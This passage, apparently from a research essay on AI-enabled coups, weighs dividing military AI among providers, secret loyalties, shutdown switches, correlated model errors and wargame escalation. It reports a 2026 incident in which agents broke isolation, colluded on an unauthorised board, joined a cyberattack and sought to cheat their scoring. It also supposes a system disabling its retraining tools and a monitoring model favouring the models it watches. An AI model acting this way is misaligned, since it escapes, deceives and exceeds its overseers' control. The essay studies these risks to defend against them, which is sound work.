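| At least one third | 5% | 14% |
| At least two thirds | 5% | 0.7% |
| All of it | 5% | 0.01% |

With three providers, it is much less likely that most of the force is disloyal, but almost three times as likely that some of it is. The provider rule makes a coup much less likely if a coup needs two thirds of the force, but more likely if one third is enough because the rest will do nothing. So the rule depends on counterbalancing, because someone has to resist the compromised share.

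The providers may also be less independent than in the example. *AI in Government* notes that leading AI models share much of their design and training data, so the same flaw could appear in several supposedly separate systems. A shared flaw would not by itself give those systems the same secret loyalty, but it could let one attacker into all of them.

### Little direct work on AI counterweights

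A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 on using AI systems as counterweights to one another found little. The most direct proposal it found is a few lines in *War Claude*, a blog post written during a dispute in early 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War. The post raises the concern that a company could stage a coup with the AI it has deployed in the military. It suggests that the department use several AIs, including one whose trained parameters are public and one developed inside the military, with none of them close to controlling half of the forces. That limit is probably too loose, because a small share of an army has sometimes been enough for a coup.

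A reader of the post objected that the AI with the weakest cybersecurity would be a weak spot for the whole military, and that the most capable AI could probably persuade the others to join it in a coup. The first objection is strongest if the systems share networks, and the second applies only if they can communicate. A government could limit shared networks and communication, but that would make it harder for its forces to fight a foreign enemy together.

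The US military is already diversifying its AI suppliers. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in May, after deals with eight leading AI developers, that the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one model (GovExec, 2026). He was concerned about depending on a single vendor. A military could therefore end up with a divided AI force that nobody had designed to resist a coup, as happened with militias first raised to fight rebels.

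### Three arrangements

The arrangement closest to counterbalancing gives each system a different controller. The army's robots might obey the chief of staff, while a fleet of police drones obeys the interior minister. A Wagner-type revolt would begin with the minister. After learning that his drones will pass to the defence ministry on a fixed date, he would send some of them to seize a headquarters and demand that the president cancel the order. Wagner's men in Syria abandoned Prigozhin by signing with Russia's defence ministry, but the drones would keep obeying the interior minister for as long as he controlled their instructions.

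The same quarrel could become a war like Sudan's if both fleets were in the capital and neither controller trusted the other to keep the terms of the merger. Replacing the soldiers with AI systems does not solve this commitment problem, because it is between the two controllers.

Machines could also give the controllers a reason to fight when no merger is planned, because a surprise cyberattack might disable or capture much of the other fleet. In the earlier bargaining example, the two sides disputed something worth 100 and fighting destroyed 20. If whichever side attacks first wins with probability f, attacking first is worth 80f to either side. When 160f is more than 100, which means the first attacker has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of winning, no peaceful split can give both sides that much, so at least one would do better to attack. If a war between machines destroyed only 10, this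 threshold would fall to about 56 per cent.

Under a shared controller, separately built systems all obey the same person or body, so neither fleet has its own commander who could revolt. A supplier that objects to an order can withhold updates or go to court, but this is closer to a strike than to an armed revolt. The supplier could stage a Wagner-type revolt only if it had secretly kept a way to direct its systems.

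Fleets with a shared controller might still fight each other if their builders had trained them to treat different orders as lawful. If a president dissolved the legislature and a court declared the order void, one company's robots might follow the president and another's the court. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that automating a military will build in an answer to whom it supports in a constitutional crisis.

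A coup by the controller himself is probably a greater danger than a war between his fleets. Sudan's Burhan formally commanded both the army and the RSF but could not move an RSF unit without Hemedti's help. The shared controller of two AI fleets might have the direct control that Burhan lacked. That control would prevent a war like Sudan's, but it would also leave nobody to resist him if he staged a coup.

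In the last arrangement, some systems act on a secret loyalty or on goals that nobody intended. The person behind a secret loyalty has little reason to stage a Wagner-type revolt. Prigozhin could bargain because everyone already knew that Wagner's men answered to him. Using a secret loyalty exposes it, and the government would then try to replace every system from that provider. The person behind it would therefore probably try to take power at once instead of asking for concessions, unless he could reveal some of the compromised systems and keep the rest hidden. A system with unintended goals might do something closer to a mutiny, such as disabling the tools its operators need to retrain it while continuing with its other work.

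A war like Sudan's would follow if the compromised systems attacked and the others resisted. The government would not know which of its remaining machines it could trust, and might have to ground loyal fleets while it checked them. But Davidson doubts that a company could easily get a secret loyalty into a real military's systems, because the military would use hundreds of specialised AI systems on different equipment, and contractors and officials would review many of the designs.

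### The five conditions in machines

Machines need no income, but they depend on supplies at least as much as soldiers do. Armed robots need electricity, ammunition, spare parts and repairs, and AI that runs in a data centre also needs chips and a network connection. A controller with his own data centres and depots could survive a break with the state, as Hemedti did. One who rents them from the government would depend on it, much as Prigozhin depended on the ministry for shells. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* points out that even countries that build military AI at home need foreign chips, models and cloud services. A foreign supplier could therefore keep one side of a civil conflict running and cut off the other.

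A government could weaken this condition by having a separate body hold the supplies and release them in small amounts. This would work better against a long war than against a coup. Wagner had enough fuel and missiles for a day's march, and drones might need only an hour. A stricter design would make each machine stop unless someone other than its controller renewed its authorisation every few hours. But an enemy who could block the renewals could stop the whole force.

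Personal loyalty to a commander carries over to AI systems in a stronger form. Some of Hemedti's and Prigozhin's men left them, but a developer can build obedience to one person into every machine. However, whoever can change a machine's instructions ultimately decides whom it obeys. A government that kept this power for itself could move an entire fleet from one commander to another, which no one could have done with Hemedti's RSF.

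The matching design choice is to build systems that obey an office instead of a person and need approval from several officials to use force at home. Forethought also wants AI systems to refuse illegal orders, but admits that it is hard to specify which orders are illegal. If systems follow the letter of the law, a ruler's AI advisers could search for loopholes that human soldiers would never take seriously. If systems defer completely to a committee or a court, that body could stage a coup itself.

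The threat of absorption, which best fitted the human revolts, has several counterparts for AI systems. The government could cancel a provider's contract, retrain the provider's systems or give them to another controller. Anthropic said that in the 2026 dispute, the Department of War threatened to remove the company's models from the department's systems unless the company gave up safeguards against two uses. Anthropic said the department also threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

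Anthropic challenged the designation and the removal order in court. Its dispute with the government resembles Wagner's in some ways, but the company had no army and would still have a business without the contract. A minister whose power rested on his drones would have more to lose than Anthropic and better means to resist.

Software could make his commitment problem worse. In the earlier example, the parallel force still had a 10 per cent chance of winning a later fight after it was absorbed, but the former controller of a reprogrammed fleet would have no chance. The army could then get 80 by fighting, so it would leave him at most 20, which is less than the 36 he could get by fighting now.

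A controller can fight his removal only if he has warning. If the government can change a fleet's controller overnight without his help, he may lose the fleet before he can react. But a controller who knows this may act at the first rumour. It would be safer to make replacement routine, with fixed terms for controllers and providers, compensation agreed in advance, and a technical handover that does not depend on the outgoing controller. A controller who already expects to leave in two years has less reason to fight removal. Retraining matters to the AI system itself only if it has goals that retraining would change, such as a secret loyalty or goals its developers did not intend.

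For machines, closeness to the seat of power depends partly on network access. Drones based beside the palace can reach it sooner than drones on the border, but a system connected to the army's communications could disrupt the capital's defences from anywhere. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* applies Forethought's hacking scenario to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. In that scenario, attackers disable some autonomous weapons and take control of others. Forethought adds that if AI from a single project designs most military systems, those systems may share software, and a few vulnerabilities could then compromise most of them.

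Separate networks, software and credentials would weaken this condition. But military planners have strong reasons to connect their forces, because connected forces fight better. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes the American strategy for linking its forces, which uses AI to organise information from across the military and includes nuclear command in one of its lines of work. A government that separated its forces completely might have the same problem as Zaire, whose air force bombed the country's own ground troops.

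The condition that other forces stand aside may matter most for AI. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a coup could succeed with 10 per cent of military AI secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90 per cent "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis. A rule that AI systems do nothing when orders conflict would help whoever moved first, even though it seems sensible for safety.

AI forces would also remove some of the uncertainty that protects governments today. Prigozhin had to guess how Russia's generals would react, and he was wrong about some of them. A plotter who knew how the developers had trained the other systems, or could test copies of them, would have to guess much less. Governments therefore need to decide in advance what AI forces should do in a coup. They could require the systems to protect a few named places and people against any armed force that lacks approval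 from more than one branch of government, and could test how the systems handle difficult cases.

The five conditions do not apply equally to the three arrangements.

| Condition | Separate controllers | Shared controller | Secret loyalty or unintended goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own supplies | Yes, if each controller has his own data centres and depots | Mostly the suppliers' control of chips and updates | Hardly needed for a quick coup |
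| Personal following | Strong by default | Strong, but to the shared controller | Strong and hidden, or absent if the goals are unintended |
| Threat of absorption | As for human commanders | A supplier may lose a contract | Retraining or an audit could end the loyalty or change the goals |
| Access to vital systems | Depends on bases and networks | The controller has it already | Depends on where the system is deployed |
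| Others stand aside | Depends on the rival controller | The controller can order it | Likely if the other systems default to inaction |

The comparison with human forces is therefore closest when the AI systems have separate controllers. When they share a controller, the main danger is the ruler himself, and the history of guards and militias is a poor guide to it.

### How machines differ from soldiers

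Software has no pay or career, so it loses nothing if its force is disbanded. This is a good reason to doubt that all the human evidence applies. For example, robots would not feel the resentment that De Bruin blames for some coup attempts, although their human officers might.

The objection is much weaker when applied to the people in charge. The bargaining model depends on what the commander expects to lose, and a minister with a drone fleet may lose his office, his money and even his freedom. Soldiers' own interests can also restrain a commander, as Prigozhin found in Syria, but a commander of machines with no interests of their own would not face that restraint.

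Unlike soldiers, software can be inspected and switched off, but inspection may miss something. Help Net Security compares the problem to malware that detects a test environment and stays inactive until it reaches a real target. Forethought warns that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its training data. It recommends that autonomous weapons have a human-controlled remote off-switch that works even if the neural network misbehaves.

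Such a switch might provide the guarantor that Sudan's merger lacked in 2023. A neutral body that could shut down either force would need no troops of its own. But whoever holds the switch could also shut down the loyal forces during a coup, so choosing the holder is as important as choosing a commander.

Dividing the switch among several holders helps. Suppose there are three, each with a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal. If any one of them can shut down the force, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one could abuse that power. If all three must agree, there is the same chance that at least one could block a needed shutdown. If any two can shut it down, both risks fall to 0.7 per cent. This works only if the holders are independent, which they would not be if the president appointed all three.

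Machines may also be more willing than soldiers to fire on their own side, which could prevent coups. The general in the guardianship example would have stayed loyal if he had known the ruler's defenders would fight.

But reluctance to fire on fellow soldiers can also keep a revolt from becoming a war, as it did in Niger in 2023. Machines with firm orders to stop the Wagner mutiny would have fought Wagner's troops in the middle of Rostov.

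Armed AI systems might also fight over coups that were not happening. Powell and Thyne had years to remove false reports from their list of coups, while an armed system might have minutes to decide whether a report is true. Guaranteed resistance is therefore most useful around a few clearly defined targets, such as the legislature. A general duty to attack any force that appears disloyal would be much more dangerous.

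### One obedient force or several?

A government could avoid war between its AI forces by having only one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the dangers of this choice. A dictator with a totally loyal army and police of drones and robots could suppress any uprising. Company insiders or foreign enemies might also use a backdoor or a cyberattack to take control of the force, whereas most weapons can only destroy an army.

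A single automated force would also lack the soldiers and officials who now refuse or delay unlawful orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says AI companies probably could not take over this role, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data on how officials use their systems.

De Bruin's findings suggest that a government that divided its force would face fewer successful coups but a higher risk of civil war. The invented figures for three providers can illustrate this tradeoff. Suppose each provider's systems form a separate fleet, and any compromised fleet attacks. If two or more fleets are compromised, assume they cooperate and the coup succeeds. If only one is compromised, the coup succeeds if the other two stand aside. Otherwise, the fleets fight.

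| Force | Chance that the other fleets stand aside | Successful coup | Fighting between fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fleet | – | 5% | 0% |
| Three fleets | 10% | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| Three fleets | 30% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Three fleets | 50% | 7.5% | 6.8% |

Under these assumptions, three fleets reduce the risk of a successful coup only if the chance of standing aside is below about 32 per cent. If that chance is 10 per cent, dividing the force lowers the risk of a successful coup by about 3 percentage points and raises the risk of fighting by about 12. Division is then worthwhile only if a successful coup would be at least four times as bad as the fighting.

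Dividing force among AI systems might well be worth the risk of fighting between them. Forethought argues that a coup leader with loyal AI could replace even his own supporters and stay in power indefinitely. Many of the fights would also be short because the attacker would be outnumbered two to one, which might deter it from attacking at all. But a war on the scale of Sudan's would be hard to justify as protection against a coup that might never have happened. Nobody knows the probabilities. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, but called the figure "very made up".

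He also suggested a design that could improve this trade-off, in which two companies' AIs would share control of each robot. One company's system would operate the robot, and the other's could only shut it down. If each system again has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, there is a 0.25 per cent chance that both are. If only the system operating the robot is compromised, the other can stop the robot without a second fleet having to fight it. Because neither company would have its own army, neither could lose one in a merger.

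This seems a better use of several providers than giving each a separate share of the force, as *War Claude* proposes. Its main weakness is that whoever controlled the shutdown system could disable the army just before a foreign attack, or before a coup by forces outside the arrangement. It also would not restrain a ruler whom both systems obey, so it would still need Forethought's rule requiring approval by several officials.

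Any such design also needs several capable AI companies. *Could a company overpower nations* points out that keeping companies equally capable conflicts with efforts to reduce the risk of AI taking over. Tech Policy Press notes that spreading the work among suppliers also makes it less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Davidson thinks several closely regulated projects would probably carry the lowest risk of a coup. But he considers the present checks on companies and the executive so weak that even a single national project carefully designed to prevent coups could be an improvement.

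## What tests and incidents show about several AI systems together

Researchers have not observed armed AI forces checking each other, so the evidence on how they would behave is indirect. It comes from exam-style tests of separately built models, simulated crises, and a July 2026 incident in which supposedly isolated AI systems worked together on a cyberattack. All of it concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Armed forces have begun to use these models for analysis and advice, but the AI that flies a drone may be quite different.

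### Do separately built models fail alike?

Buying AI from several providers protects a government only if their systems do not all fail in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average in the first set and 60 per cent in the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 13 and 33 per cent respectively.

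Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, because many questions have one tempting wrong answer that two unrelated models might both choose. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore compared the shared errors of each pair among 38 models with how often the other models converged on the same wrong answers. They still found more shared failure than this baseline predicts.

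They also found that real differences between models reduce shared failure. They measured difference by running the models' answers to open-ended questions through a compression program, which shrinks two texts more when they share patterns. Across ten benchmarks, the excess shared failure was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar.

Coming from different companies is a much weaker sign that models are independent, especially for the best models, which a military would presumably want. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even after accounting for common makers and designs. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model picked the better of two answers in 400 cases and was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time.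 Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean independence and 1 would mean identical errors. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Hossain and colleagues estimate that n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. By that formula, these three models provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges (3 / 2.12). Each model made only about 30 errors, so the correlation could plausibly be between 0.42 and 0.68. Among the six leading models in the study, the errors of two models from different companies were about as correlated as those of two of Google's Gemini models.

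To illustrate how much this could matter for a divided force, suppose that each of three fleets has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly treating a coup leader's orders as lawful. If their failures have a correlation of 0.56, the probability that a given pair both fail is 0.05² + 0.56 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 2.9 per cent.

| Fleets that obey the coup leader | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
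| At least one | 14% | 7–9% |
| Two given fleets | 0.25% | 2.9% |
| All three | 0.01% | 0.8–2.9% |

When the fleets' failures are correlated, they are less likely to fight each other, because they more often make the same choice. But the chance that all three obey the coup leader, leaving none to resist, becomes at least 65 times as high.

The last row gives a range because the correlation between pairs does not determine how often all three fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in its sample, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. This is 5.2 per cent of the problems, compared with the 2.3 per cent predicted from the correlations between pairs. Seventeen is a small number of cases, and any mistakes in the answer key would make every model look wrong. Even so, a government that tested its suppliers only in pairs could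 underestimate the risk that all of them fail together.

Armed systems that refuse illegal orders would need to understand the law, and models share errors about law too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But on 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the 15 was right.

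This suggests that a veto could stop more illegal orders than a vote. That supports Davidson's design, in which a second company's system can shut a robot down but do nothing else. The 98.4 per cent figure overstates the benefit, though, because one of 15 models will sometimes be right by luck. If any of 15 systems could veto an order, the force would also refuse many lawful ones.

Shared errors could also enter through software that AI writes for weapons. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, in tests, programs written by twelve models often failed on the same inputs. Combining programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Combining programs from different models still worked better than combining several from one model.

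*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) traces such overlap to makers that train on the same public data, start from the same base models and use the same tests. It recommends measuring independence directly, and again after every update. A government that did this could choose suppliers whose systems actually differ, instead of assuming that more companies means more independence. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with weaker, openly available ones, but the weaker models gave wrong answers about a third of the time, so they would make poor guards.

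These studies weaken the assumption that separate suppliers have independent flaws. They provide much less evidence about secret loyalties, which somebody has to create on purpose. But a loyalty hidden in a base model that two companies used could end up in both companies' systems if it survived their further training.

### Do models escalate against each other?

A divided force is supposed to prevent coups partly because each side fears the other. In simulated crises, however, models have often answered threats with more force. In early wargames by Rivera and colleagues (2024), language models acted for eight invented countries over 14 days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated suddenly, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

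In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The crises included disputes over resources, threats to a regime's survival and fears of a first strike. On each turn, each side announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

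At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models sometimes reduced their violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. When one side took an action at the nuclear level, including threats, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into full war.

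These results weaken the assumption that two AI forces would deter each other. But every game began with a crisis under way, so Payne could not count the crises that deterrence would have prevented.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's play a great deal. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of the games. Prigozhin also faced a deadline, since his force was due to lose its independence on a fixed date. An AI adviser that recommends patience in ordinary tests might recommend an attack as a merger approaches. But Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

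In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models also argued for acting before the balance shifted, the same reasoning that leads the army in the bargaining example to attack a growing rival. But the scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not return, so the models may just have been responding to that.

Using the same model on both sides did not guarantee peace. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games, but they suggest that a government that bought two fleets from one company could not assume the fleets would avoid fighting each other.

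The main objection is that models may not behave in deployment as they do in games. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". The prompts described one leader as risk-tolerant, the rules set conditions for victory, and every game ended with a winner. A model may play to win a game that it recognises as fiction and behave differently when it controls real weapons. Commanders would also presumably test a system and limit what it could do before giving it weapons. The results are therefore poor estimates of how often AI forces would fight, but they are a good reason not to assume restraint.

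*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a larger and more controlled test, in which models gave advice but did not face an opponent. Eight models answered 9,514 prompts five times each, giving about 380,000 responses. The prompts came from 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation. In those 76, the share of responses recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, but only 1.9 per cent of the time.

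A small risk per decision can become a large risk over a long crisis, which may explain part of the gap between this low rate and Payne's results. His players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 1.9 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it at least once. That is still less than half of what Payne observed, and the rest of the gap could come from his scenarios, the presence of an opponent or the different models.

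Jensen and colleagues also found that 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of advice in escalation scenarios. Models may make similar mistakes on factual questions, as the studies of shared errors suggest, and still differ on how much force to use. This gives some support to the idea that fleets from different makers would not all respond to a crisis in the same way.

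It also means that one fleet might fight where another would stand aside. Even a single model was inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A plotter who tested copies of the other side's AI would therefore learn less about what it would do than if its choices were fixed, and the government would have the same difficulty with its own forces. Part of the inconsistency came from the test, which reordered the options each time and used a setting that adds randomness. A military could make its systems more predictable.

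### Do systems meant to be separate act together?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

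Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. They were not trying to seize power. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent soon joined it. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined partly because they thought it would help the group's research and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

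This weakens the assumption that systems will stay separate because their operator intended them to. It is also relevant to De Bruin's point that separate forces find it hard to coordinate a plot. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of the first message. One agent then handed out hundreds of assignments, although the coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

The agents also seemed to lack the caution that kept Russian officers from joining Prigozhin. A general who backs a failed revolt may go to prison, but these agents risked at most a failed test. Some accepted that risk and ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, to give the others useful information. If military AI behaved the same way, a revolt among connected systems might spread much faster than one among soldiers.

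But one developer ran all of these agents, so the incident tests isolation and not diversity of makers. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They had similar tasks, and all stood to gain from deceiving the same scoring system. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations, and some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Systems from rival companies, serving controllers with opposed interests, might have much less reason to help one another.

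The incident therefore supports treating one provider's systems as a bloc, as in the earlier example of three fleets. If some revolt, a government should not count on the others to resist. The danger is greatest when systems develop goals that nobody intended, since no human plotter organised the agents in the incident.

The evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any important removals. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

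### Can one model police another?

When GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the records, it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues worried that its summaries might make the agents' reasoning look better than it was. They found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but doubted they would have noticed. This matters for any design in which one AI system watches another, including the one in which two companies share control of each robot.

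Tests in which models grade other models point to a similar weakness. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same company as the judge.

Such favouritism can arise without any sympathy between models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. A shutdown system could likewise leave a robot running because it made the same mistake as the robot about whether an order was lawful. With the error correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, both systems would fail together 2.9 per cent of the time, instead of the 0.25 per cent calculated earlier for independent systems. One system alone would fail 5 per cent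 of the time, so adding the second would prevent less than half of those failures, instead of 95 per cent.

These studies give only indirect evidence of whether one AI system would report another's rebellion. The judges in them make honest mistakes about whether an answer is right, while a watchdog may have to report a system that it knows is disobeying. A more direct test would have one company's model monitor another's, make the second model break its instructions in some runs, and count how often the first reports it or shuts it down. Researchers could repeat the test with two models from the same company to see whether monitoring works better when the models come from different companies.
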